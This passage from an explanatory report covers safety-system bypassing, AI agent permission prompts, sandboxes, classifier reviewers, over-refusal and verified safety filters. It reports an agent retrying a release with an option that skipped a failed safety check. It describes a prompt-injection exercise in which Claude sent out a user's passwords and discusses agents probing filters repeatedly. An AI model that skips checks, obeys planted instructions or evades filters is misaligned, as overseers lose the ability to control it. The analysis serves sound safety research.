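Blocking the bypass can still be right when false interventions are common, if the hazard is severe enough. With the detector above, a block means the sensitive setting still catches the extra hazards that frequent bypassing would let through, but staff then face all 2,478 false interventions. Whoever chooses the block needs to weigh those against the extra hazards caught, and should expect people to look for a way around it.

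Cutting false alarms has worked when designers could give the system better information or more time. Terrain warning systems gained a map, and the F-16 gained time because an automatic pull-up can start later than a pilot's. Hospitals had neither, so they mostly accepted later alarms for small problems, and they can't yet show that patients are better off. If a detector is poor, the hazard develops quickly and nobody has a better sensor, cutting false alarms means missing more hazards. Blocking the bypass, or having a second person check, may then be safer.

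Cutting the false alarms first and then blocking the bypass also works. Google made its checks accurate before it made them compulsory, and the standard for switches on machine guards follows the same order.

### What a temporary, logged bypass adds

Even a good protection system sometimes has to be off, for instance during repairs, and the main danger is that it stays off. Suppose staff bypass it 20 times a year for two hours each. The plant is then unprotected for 40 hours, or about 0.5% of the year. If they forget to end one of those bypasses for three months, the share rises to about 25%. If every bypass instead ended automatically after 12 hours, the same lapse would raise the total to only 50 hours, or about 0.6%.

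The worst bypasses in the accident reports lasted for years. The FAA meant its inhibit on Guam to be temporary, but it lasted two and a half years, and the ventilation protection on Deepwater Horizon had reportedly been bypassed for five. If these bypasses had had expiry dates, somebody would have had to renew them and give a reason. That would not have guaranteed a better decision, since a manager can renew a bypass as a formality, but a named person would have had to decide each time.

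A log also gives designers the evidence they need to cut false alarms. If staff bypass the same function on every shift and give the same reason, the plant has found a design fault. Google's "Not useful" button similarly sends each complaint to people who can fix the check, and a check that receives enough complaints is switched off.

The log is useful only if workers use it. If an official bypass takes a form, a signature and a half-hour wait, or if managers punish people who ask for one, workers will go back to using spare keys and bridged wires, creating bypasses that leave no record and never expire.

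## What happens when AI systems ask, refuse or warn too often?

Users of AI coding agents approve nearly every action the agent asks about, and many turn off the approval requests. When Anthropic included a dangerous command among the requests, paid testers stopped it only about one time in seven. Anthropic and OpenAI now confine their agents to a limited workspace and have a second AI model review riskier actions. These models rarely block harmless actions in ordinary use, but the share of dangerous actions they miss ranges from under 1% to 81%, depending on the test. Developers have also cut needless refusals by chatbots, though there is much less evidence on how users react to refusals.

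### Approving almost everything

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write software and can act on the user's computer, for example by editing files or running commands. At first, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, could read files freely but had to ask before changing one, running a command or using the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, approval fatigue showed up within weeks.

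Most alarms go off at a sign of danger, but an AI system asks for permission based on the type of action. A request to run routine tests looks much like a request to delete a database. The alarm threshold is about as low as it can go, and very few prompts concern anything harmful.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same announcement shows how many users had stopped the prompts from appearing:

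- 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.
- 62% of users had at some point turned the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.
- About 48% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run any command, or nearly any, without asking.

These are records of what users did, so they are better evidence of bypassing than the German survey of machine guards, which relied on estimates. They don't record why. OpenAI attributes similar behaviour with its own agent, Codex, to frustration. OpenAI's paper *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff let Codex run every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

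Users also hand over more control as they gain experience. The Decoder reports Anthropic's finding that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in. That can be a sensible way to supervise, but it only works if someone is watching and notices the problem before the command has run. The comparison may be slightly misleading, since people who disliked giving the agent freedom may have stopped using it before their 750th session.

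Better agents could explain part of the trend. Anthropic found that its staff stepped in 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

An independent survey suggests that even careful developers often approve AI agents' actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they did this for seven types of action. About 64% often did so for at least one type. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code the agent wrote, which was not significantly lower than the 67% among the rest. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who did not (43%). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how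 often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more. The answers are self-reported, and people may underreport a habit that embarrasses them.

### Were the prompts harmless, or did nobody read them?

An approval rate of 97% can result from careful review or from approving requests without reading them. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful user rejects those 30 and approves the rest. A user who rejects 30 at random without reading any also approves 97%, but on average stops only about one of the harmful requests.

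Researchers can check whether users read requests by planting a dangerous one, since a user who rejects it has probably read it. Anthropic ran this kind of simulated hazard test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured.

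Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected it. If they had rejected prompts at random, at the 3% rate of ordinary users, about 32 would have done so. Some were therefore reading the prompts, but most either weren't or didn't recognise the danger.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Anthropic also ran the test to support replacing the prompts. Rejections fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which looks like the cry-wolf effect. But testers who click through prompts quickly see more of them, so those who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. Randomly assigning testers to see the dangerous command early or late would separate the two explanations.

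Other evidence shows that users read requests that seem worth reading. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan is written in ordinary language and comes when the user has a choice to make. Many commands are much harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The prompt looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. The study examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. In 80, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. Like the counts of alarm deaths in hospitals, these reports can't show how often the same habits do no harm.

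Clear wording doesn't always stop people from approving actions the user never requested. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as booking an airport ride. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group read a plain description of every action and approved or denied it. They approved 40% of the unrequested actions.

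Those participants paid attention to what they were approving. They let the assistant phone the airport in 88% of cases but post publicly about the trip in only 21%. People probably approved some unrequested actions because they liked the idea, so such actions are a weaker test of attention than dangerous commands. The session was also too short for much fatigue to build up.

Another group in the same experiment set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but stopped only about 40% of the unrequested actions instead of 60%. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that people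 automatically answer more carefully when they see fewer prompts.

Researchers could have independent reviewers grade a random sample of the requests users approved to find out how many were harmful. They could also record how long users take to answer, since nobody can read a long command in half a second. Without such data, a high approval rate is only weak evidence of fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against the opposite mistake of treating repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust, because they may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver.

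### Confining the agent

An AI agent can ask for permission less often if it works in a *sandbox*, a confined workspace, enforced by the operating system, that makes most harmful actions impossible. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox in which the agent can change files only in the current project's folder and connect only to approved servers. The sandbox needs both limits, because an agent with free network access could send out secret files, and one that can alter files anywhere could remove the network limit. The user gets a prompt only when the agent tries to go outside these limits.

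Anthropic measured an 84% drop in the prompts its own staff had to answer. The company did not publish how many harmful actions got through before and after.

A sandbox doesn't have to judge whether an action is dangerous, so it also works when someone has fooled the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into pasting in instructions that, among ordinary set-up steps, told Claude to send out the employee's cloud passwords. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A reviewer that checks whether the user asked for the action would find that the user had, but limits on files and network connections would have stopped it.

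A sandbox's protection depends on which exceptions it allows. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had Anthropic's own servers on its approved list. Instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic closed the gap after an outsider reported it. Strict limits also block useful work, since many tasks need the network, and users who tire of adding exceptions can turn the sandbox off.

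A smaller change is to narrow what each permission covers. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. In the researchers' design, that button granted permission only within a defined boundary, such as one folder. Participants used it more often, but each click granted less access.

### A second model that reviews each action

Anthropic's auto mode replaces the user's approval with a *classifier*, a model that allows or blocks actions. The agent can read files and edit files within the project without review, because a developer can usually undo the edits. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

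Anthropic's system for blocking dangerous actions works in two stages. The first makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking. By itself it would wrongly block 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage reasons through whatever the first one flagged, which cuts the false blocks to 0.4% but raises the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic chose the setting that interrupts less, as the designers of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X did when they penalised alerts.

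OpenAI's version for Codex combines a sandbox with a reviewer. In an illustrative internal sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which allowed 713 and denied seven. Codex found another way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, it would have stopped 720 times.

The published error rates depend heavily on the test:

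| Reviewer and test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers, one planted command each | 86.4% | not measured |
| Anthropic, the same planted commands | 11% | not measured |
| Anthropic, 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 17% | not measured |
| Anthropic, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | not measured |
| Anthropic, 10,000 actions by its staff's agents | not measured | 0.4% |
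| OpenAI, artificial cases of an agent overstepping | 9.7% | not measured |
| OpenAI, artificial cases of planted instructions | 0.7% | not measured |
| OpenAI, staff requests to leave the sandbox | not measured | about 0.9% |
| Independent test of Anthropic's mode, ambiguous tasks | 81% | 19.8% |

OpenAI's 0.9% is the share of user-approved requests that were denied. If users approve things they shouldn't, some of those denials were correct, so the true false-block rate is probably lower. Anthropic's 17% represents about nine misses, and with so few cases the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%.

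The last row comes from besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which describes a stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cleaning up old branches of code without naming them. The agent took 253 actions, of which 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and the system let through 115 of those (81%). Ninety-three of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, and it missed 70% of the unauthorised actions that did. Another Claude model did most of the labelling, with some human checks, and different judges could disagree about what a vague request authorises. Real tasks are rarely so consistently vague, so 81% is too pessimistic for ordinary use. But Anthropic found the same weakness in its own misses, where the classifier usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

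In its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic says it then strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, reducing the share of artificial attacks the classifier missed from 12% to 7%. This may have raised the false-block rate, but the announcement gives no new figure. Gusto, a customer, had at least one denial in about 10% of sessions, but there is no count of how many denials were mistakes.

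Even if a classifier blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, most of its blocks could be mistaken. If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous and the classifier stops eight of them, it also blocks about 40 harmless ones, so about 1 block in 6 is right. In auto mode, though, most blocks don't reach the user. The agent gets the refusal and the reason for it, and usually tries a safer route. The user hears about a block only if the agent can't find one, or after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

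AI agents can also bypass safety checks. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that, when a safety check failed during a software release, retried with an option that skipped the check. Human operators often bypass safety systems out of annoyance, but an agent can do it just to finish its task, which is why both companies stop an agent after repeated denials.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so other differences between the sessions could explain part of the gap.

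Auto mode has since become the default mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A useful measure of its success would be whether fewer than a quarter of sessions now start with all checks off. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, but someone who reviews only a few a week may get little practice.

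### Refusals of harmless requests

*Over-refusal* occurs when a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. It is a false alarm that also leaves the user without an answer. The user can rephrase the question, give up or try another model.

XSTest, a benchmark that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, contains 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Researchers also count refusals of 200 unsafe prompts, because a model that never refused anything would get a perfect score on the safe prompts alone. In the original tests, Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of the safe prompts, while OpenAI's GPT-4 refused fewer than one in ten. Both models are long out of date, and developers have had years to train on prompts like these.

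OR-Bench, released in 2024 by Justin Cui and colleagues, is much larger, with about 80,000 prompts in ten categories, including roughly 1,000 that models found especially hard. Language models rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones that still looked suspicious, and other models filtered out any that remained harmful. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts generally also refused more of the harmless ones, so much of the difference between models came from where they set the threshold for refusing rather than how well they told the two kinds of request apart.

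Neither benchmark measures how often models needlessly refuse ordinary users. If a model refused 10% of the prompts in such a test, and 1 in 200 real requests were like those prompts, it would needlessly refuse 1 request in 2,000.

Developers measure unnecessary refusals more directly when they add a separate classifier to screen for dangerous requests, such as those about chemical weapons. In a 2025 paper, Anthropic reported that an early version of its *constitutional classifiers* refused too many harmless requests. The revised version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and cut the success rate of attacks in an artificial test from 86% to 4.4%. A later version, described in January 2026, refused about 0.05% of real traffic.

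As with blocked actions, most of these refusals would still be false if dangerous requests are rare. If 100 of a million requests are dangerous and the classifier stops 95 of them, about 1 refusal in 40 would be correct at a false refusal rate of 0.38%, and about 1 in 6 at 0.05%.

Developers have changed their models as well as their classifiers. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that earlier versions had often refused requests unnecessarily and said the new ones were much less likely to. OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to give as much help as it safely can instead of choosing between answering fully and refusing. For example, it can give general information but leave out the details that would make an answer dangerous. This approach resembles the graded alarms described earlier.

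When Anthropic's classifiers interrupted a conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, users could continue it with Sonnet 4, an older and less guarded model that the company considered less capable of helping with such weapons. This made the interruptions less annoying while keeping the safeguard on the more capable model.

People have also removed refusals from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and shared the altered versions. It is unclear how many users choose these versions because of needless refusals. Some want answers that any careful developer would refuse, and others want a model that is free or runs on their own computer. The claim that over-refusal drives people to less guarded models is therefore an inference. By contrast, Anthropic has counted the coding sessions that start with permission checks off.

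## What does this mean for AI held to pessimistic verified models?

A proof that a safety filter stops dangerous actions applies only while the filter is on. A more cautious filter blocks more safe actions, which gives people more reason to turn it off. Even a little more time with the filter off can cancel the benefit of a much stronger proof. It is uncertain how often this would happen with AI, because much of the evidence concerns tired or annoyed people. Evidence about organisations that weakened their own safety systems is a better guide to what an AI company might do.

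### How the proposal works

Some researchers want advanced AI to meet standards like those for aircraft and nuclear plants. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone can't provide this assurance, because testers can miss a serious failure and an AI may meet situations that no test covered. They propose three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain
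- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which checks the AI or its output against the specification and produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

The verifier only needs to establish what the AI's output would do according to the model, so the AI itself can remain a black box.

Engineers can give some uncertainties a probability, such as the chance that a sensor fails, but they may have no reliable figure for others, such as what a person will do next. For the second kind, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should contain a set of possible behaviours, and that the verifier should check that the specification holds for each one. This is called a *pessimistic model*, because an action counts as safe only if it is safe in the worst case in the set. They also want the model to include too many possible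 effects rather than too few, where feasible.

Critics object that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. Accounting for more possible cases makes the guarantee more likely to hold in reality, but each added case can only remove actions from those the AI is permitted to take.

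The proposal is still mostly a research programme. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its research areas but describes some of them as challenging to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that predict well and that a verifier can analyse. Good predictions are not enough by themselves, because errors in observation, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions, as Yu (2026) points out in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works.

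### How a filter uses the model

Engineers can prove some properties of a system before it runs, but a safety filter checks each action during use. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey of these methods, describes a monitor that detects imminent safety violations and a backup controller that supplies a safe response, such as the F-16's automatic pull-up. In the widely used Simplex design, the ordinary controller can be complicated and unverified because a simple, verifiable controller takes over when the system nears danger.

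A typical filter works as follows:

1. The AI proposes an action.
2. The filter calculates every situation that could follow, according to the model.
3. It checks whether the backup controller could keep the system safe from each of those situations.
4. If so, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup controller acts instead.

*Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) describes a *least restrictive* filter, which lets the ordinary controller run until the system reaches the edge of the region the model classifies as safe. A more pessimistic model has a smaller safe region, so the filter intervenes sooner.

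Suppose a delivery robot takes three seconds to cross a corridor, and someone is walking towards the crossing at 1.5 metres a second. The robot can cross safely if the person is more than 4.5 metres away. The filter can't predict how fast the person will move, so it uses the fastest speed in its model. In the table's calculations, the person is equally likely to be at any distance up to 30 metres.

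| Fastest speed in the model | Filter blocks if the person is within | All crossings blocked | Safe crossings blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s (walking) | 4.5 m | 15% | 0% |
| 4 m/s (running) | 12 m | 40% | 29% |
| 8 m/s (sprinting) | 24 m | 80% | 76% |

The effects of separate uncertainties also multiply. If the model allows for running and for a slipping wheel that doubles the crossing time, the filter blocks whenever the person is within 24 metres, the same distance as for sprinting.

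The wider set does protect people who run. If 1 person in 1,000 runs at 4 metres a second, then about once in 4,000 crossings the second filter stops a dangerous crossing that the first would allow. For each of these, it also blocks about 1,000 safe crossings that the first would allow. That may be a good trade if the robot is heavy enough to kill, but people waiting for deliveries will mostly notice the safe crossings it blocks.

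### How many safe actions filters block

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured this trade-off in a simulated maze, where a planner pushed a ball towards a goal with a block somewhere in the maze. The filter checked each set of five pushes using camera images and the ball's position and speed, and braked the ball if it predicted a collision. The researchers set each filter's threshold using dangerous actions kept out of its training, so that it would miss only a chosen share of similar ones.

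The study compared a filter that used the planner's own compressed summary of the images with one that used a summary trained only to predict danger and one that used exact positions from the simulator.

| Share of safe actions blocked, when the filter may miss: | 0.2% of dangerous actions | 2% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own summary | 67% | 30% | 4% |
| Summary trained on danger | 28% | 16% | 4% |
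| Exact positions | 60% | 26% | 5% |

Every filter blocked far more safe actions as the permitted miss rate fell. *AnySafe* (2025) reports the same tendency in filters for an object-sweeping robot, which intervened earlier and kept wider margins at a stricter setting. The exact positions contain everything needed to predict a collision, so the poor result of the filter that used them probably reflects the small classifier the researchers trained on them.

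The planner's summary left out the block. Mootz and colleagues tested the filter on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same push dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter couldn't tell the scenes apart, so it rejected the push in both scenes of 484 pairs and allowed it in both scenes of the other 116. The filter met its overall limit of 2%, but it missed 15% of the actions that the block made dangerous. A filter can therefore meet a guarantee about all hazards and still do much worse on one kind.

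Without a filter, the ball reached 72% of the reachable goals but hit a wall or the block in 48% of runs. With the planner's summary, collisions fell to 4% of runs, but the ball reached only 39% of the goals. The filter trained on danger cut collisions to 7% and still let the ball reach 72% of the goals. Better information therefore removed most of the conflict between safety and usefulness, as the terrain map did for aircraft. This evidence comes from one simulated maze where about 1 random action in 6 was dangerous, and danger is much rarer in most real uses.

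*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives a theoretical version of the same result. Its method subtracts a penalty from each action's usefulness in proportion to how harmful the action looks to an overseer. If the overseer separates harmful actions from a safe default twice as clearly, half the penalty is certain to be enough.

Some false blocks would remain even with a perfect model. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads a program's code and allows it only with proof that it will never perform a forbidden operation. A program might search for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden operation only if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and mathematicians have not settled whether it is. Pérez-Acle proves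 that any finite set of checkable rules that never approves an unsafe program will fail to approve some safe ones.

The theorem covers only the worst case, so it does not show how often ordinary programs run into the problem. Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest that it is rare unless someone designs a program to cause it. A gatekeeper can also avoid the problem by using a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, and leaving the remaining programs undecided.

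### The risk while the filter is off

A proof about a filter doesn't guarantee safety during a task that the filter does not check. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that a Simplex system is guaranteed to stay safe only if the backup controller and the module that switches to it run in every control cycle. An operating system crash can end this protection, as can a deliberate bypass.

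The bypass formula from the section on industrial plants can be adapted to give the risk per task. Let e be the proven limit on the risk of serious harm per task while the filter is on, p the risk per task while it is off, and b the share of tasks with the filter off. Then:

Total risk per task ≤ (1 − b) × e + b × p

Suppose the risk without a filter is 1 in 1,000. A strict filter provably limits the risk to 1 in a million but is off for 1% of tasks. A looser one limits it to 5 in a million but is off for only 0.1%.

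| | Limit while on (e) | Off-time (b) | Risk while off (p) | Total risk per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | 1 in a million | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | about 11 |
| Looser filter | 5 in a million | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | about 6 |
| Strict filter, bypassed after blocks | 1 in a million | 1% | 1 in 100 | about 101 |
| Looser filter, bypassed after blocks | 5 in a million | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | about 15 |
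| Strict filter, locked on | 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1 in 1,000 | about 1.1 |

The looser filter's proven limit is five times higher, but its total risk is little more than half the strict filter's. Even a perfect proof, with e at zero, would only lower the strict filter's total from 11 in a million to 10. The strict filter is safer overall only if its off-time exceeds the looser filter's by less than 0.4 percentage points, which is the difference between the two limits (4 in a million) divided by p.

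The third and fourth rows account for people bypassing the filter when it blocks them. Suppose the filter blocks 10% of tasks, including nearly all of the dangerous ones. If 1 in 1,000 tasks is dangerous, then about 1 in 100 blocked tasks is dangerous. So someone who turns the filter off only to get a blocked task done runs about ten times the average risk. Checking each task carefully before bypassing the filter would lower p again.

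The limit e must also allow for mistakes in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a model whose probability of being wrong is at most ε at each step. A proof about n steps then holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in a million and a task takes 10,000 steps, the guarantee could fail for about 1 task in 100. Designers can reduce ε by making the model more pessimistic, but this tends to increase b. The safest model is therefore usually less pessimistic than the one with the strongest proof, unless something keeps b down.

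### What the proofs about ACAS X found

ACAS X, the planned successor to the collision avoidance system in airliners, shows how a pessimistic model compares with a real system. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) first worked out a *safe region* for each instruction ACAS X can give, such as "climb" or "do not descend". The region contains the relative positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the instruction will avoid a near collision. The team proved this with a computer program that checks proofs.

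The proof assumes that sensors measure everything perfectly, that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that the pilot responds within a set time. During that time, the pilot may climb or descend harder, and the model assumes the worst case. The team then compared the regions with the advice in the ACAS X table at all 648.6 billion points that define it.

With a pilot delay of three seconds, either the advice was provably safe or no available advice was, at 97.7% of points. The published figure doesn't separate these two outcomes, so it doesn't show that the proof covers 97.7% of encounters. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table's advice was not provably safe but other advice would have been.

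Some of these mismatches were real faults. In one, an aircraft was climbing towards a descending one and would have passed safely through its altitude. The table's advisory was "do not climb", and a pilot who obeyed would have levelled off and nearly collided with the other aircraft about 20 seconds later. The team traced the problem largely to poor estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers were improving that part of the system.

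Other mismatches arose because the model pessimistically assumed that the pilot would follow a single instruction forever, whereas ACAS X can change its advice a second later. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledged that their regions might be overly conservative, especially where the table gave no alert, and that this caused false alarms in the comparison. When the team later allowed for one follow-up instruction, mismatches fell below a billion in every version they tested.

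Jeannin and colleagues discussed with the developers how to build the regions into ACAS X. One option was to use the regions as a safety filter, checking each final instruction in flight and replacing it if necessary. That would prevent the faulty instructions but would probably add alerts in many encounters where ACAS X could safely wait, which its designers had worked to avoid. In the comparison, the false alarms went to engineers, who had time to investigate them, rather than to pilots.

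The proofs also depend on what the two pilots do. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses one of these proofs, notes that the models are safe only under assumptions such as the pilot's reaction time. European crews flew only a little over half of the present system's advisories correctly, so a proof that assumes the pilot obeys would not cover many real encounters. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, relaxed another assumption by letting the pilot of the other aircraft make independent decisions. Such a proof covers more real encounters, but fewer advisories can be proved safe under it.

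### Lock the filter on, or make it less cautious?

One view is that, for risks that could kill very many people, developers should accept a less useful AI and prevent operators from turning off its filter. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that, above some level of risk, developers should have to show that their system is safe. They also describe hardware that works only in certain places, stops after a set time, or erases its private keys if someone tampers with it. Designers could use similar hardware to stop an AI from running without its filter. If such a lock works, the strict filter is by far the safest choice in the table above.

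A lock also needs a safe fallback. A coding agent can usually stop safely, but if an AI that balances a power grid stops, it may cause the harm the filter is meant to prevent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that controls machines, lists up-to-date measurements, workable corrective actions and a fallback among the things a safety filter needs. Without an override, a false block can also delay something urgent, as the drug alert in Philadelphia did. And people may take blocked tasks to another company's AI. If 1% of tasks move to an AI with no filter, the risk to society is the same as if the strict filter had been off for those tasks.

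The opposite view is that designers should make the filter less cautious until people leave it on, as the F-16's engineers did. They can do this without permitting more danger by giving the filter better information. They can also help the AI propose acceptable actions. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), an earlier design called Neural Simplex sends limited information from the safe controller to the complicated one to reduce unnecessary switches to the backup.

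Loosening the filter itself is riskier, because a company sees the blocks every day but may never see the catastrophe they guard against. If it loosens the filter whenever users complain, complaints will fall each time, and it will see no sign of the added risk until an accident. The blocks that seem absurdly pessimistic may be the ones that protect against something nobody has seen before.

The choice between these views depends mainly on whether anyone can keep off-time close to zero. A developer can make that easier by limiting the locked filter's specification to catastrophic outcomes and leaving ordinary mistakes to checks that users can override. The filter would then block far fewer safe actions, and fewer people would want to bypass it.

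### Does the evidence about people apply to AI?

Much of the evidence in the earlier sections concerns people who grew tired, annoyed or distrustful. An AI does not lose sleep, and a thousand false blocks from a filter need not make it less responsive to the next one. Nurses' response times and students' probability matching are therefore weak evidence of how an AI would react.

But an AI can keep trying. If a filter misses 2% of dangerous actions, an agent that tries 35 different dangerous ways to finish a task has about an even chance of getting one through, assuming the filter judges each attempt independently. In practice, the attempts might all fail for the same reason, or the agent might learn from each refusal and succeed sooner. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions, so their guarantee doesn't yet cover actions chosen by a planner, which they leave to future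 work. A persistent AI could increase e while the filter is still running, whereas persistent people mostly increase b by switching the filter off. An agent that can change its own settings could increase b as well.

People still decide whether the filter runs. Users of AI agents are the group most like the operators in earlier sections, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off. A filter that substitutes a safe action without asking should annoy them less than a prompt does. It could still annoy them if it makes the task fail or take much longer.

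A company that builds or runs an AI is more like the organisations in the accident reports. The FAA inhibited the altitude warning on Guam, and Uber's engineers delayed their car's emergency braking. These were deliberate decisions to avoid unwanted alerts or interventions, and they didn't depend on anyone being tired. An AI company has the same reason to weaken a filter that blocks useful work, and a competitor with a weaker filter could win its customers. This evidence applies better to AI companies than the laboratory experiments do, but it consists of a few cases that investigators examined because something went wrong, so it can't show how often companies give in to the pressure.

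Competition could also favor verified AI. Customers such as hospitals and banks may prefer an AI with a proof, and Dalrymple and colleagues think that such systems could remain competitive. In the maze, whether the planner stayed competitive depended on the filter. The filter trained on danger did not reduce the number of goals the planner reached, but the one that used the planner's own summary reduced it by almost half.

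A company's decision also affects many more tasks than a worker's. A factory worker who bridges a switch disables the guard on one machine, but a company that turns off a filter to meet a deadline could remove it from every copy of the AI at once. If it did so for one month in a year, the strict filter's total risk would rise from 11 in a million to about 93. But a company is easier to inspect than thousands of workers. It keeps records, and a regulator can fine it or require it to prove that the filter was on.

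### What a deployer could report beside the proof

The proof gives only e, so a company that deploys such an AI would also need to report how it used the filter.

The pressure to bypass the filter grows with the share of safe actions it blocks. The company could estimate this share by having experts review a random sample of blocked actions, or by replaying them in a simulator. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) describes a filter that comes with its own statistical guarantee. It tests random plans for what the system could do after the proposed action and intervenes only if it finds no safe one. If it tests at least 225 plans, each intervention comes with 99% confidence that no more than 5% of the plans it could have drawn were safe. That percentage depends on how the filter draws its plans, since it may rarely draw the safe ones.

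A record of overrides should include the reason for each one and its outcome, which gives an estimate of p. If 3,000 bypassed tasks led to no serious harm, the company could be 95% confident that p was below about 1 in 1,000 for tasks like those. Catastrophes are too rare for this method, so a cautious report would assume a high p for them.

Off-time should include every task the filter did not check, whether because of an override, a crash or an unfiltered copy of the AI. An auditor could compare the filter's log with the record of the AI's actions and count any action without a matching check. The longest gap matters as well as the total, because a filter that is on 99% of the time could be off for about 14 minutes every day or for more than three and a half days in a row once a year. The company should also report misses separately for each kind of hazard, because a low overall miss rate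 can hide a high rate for one hazard, as it did in the maze.
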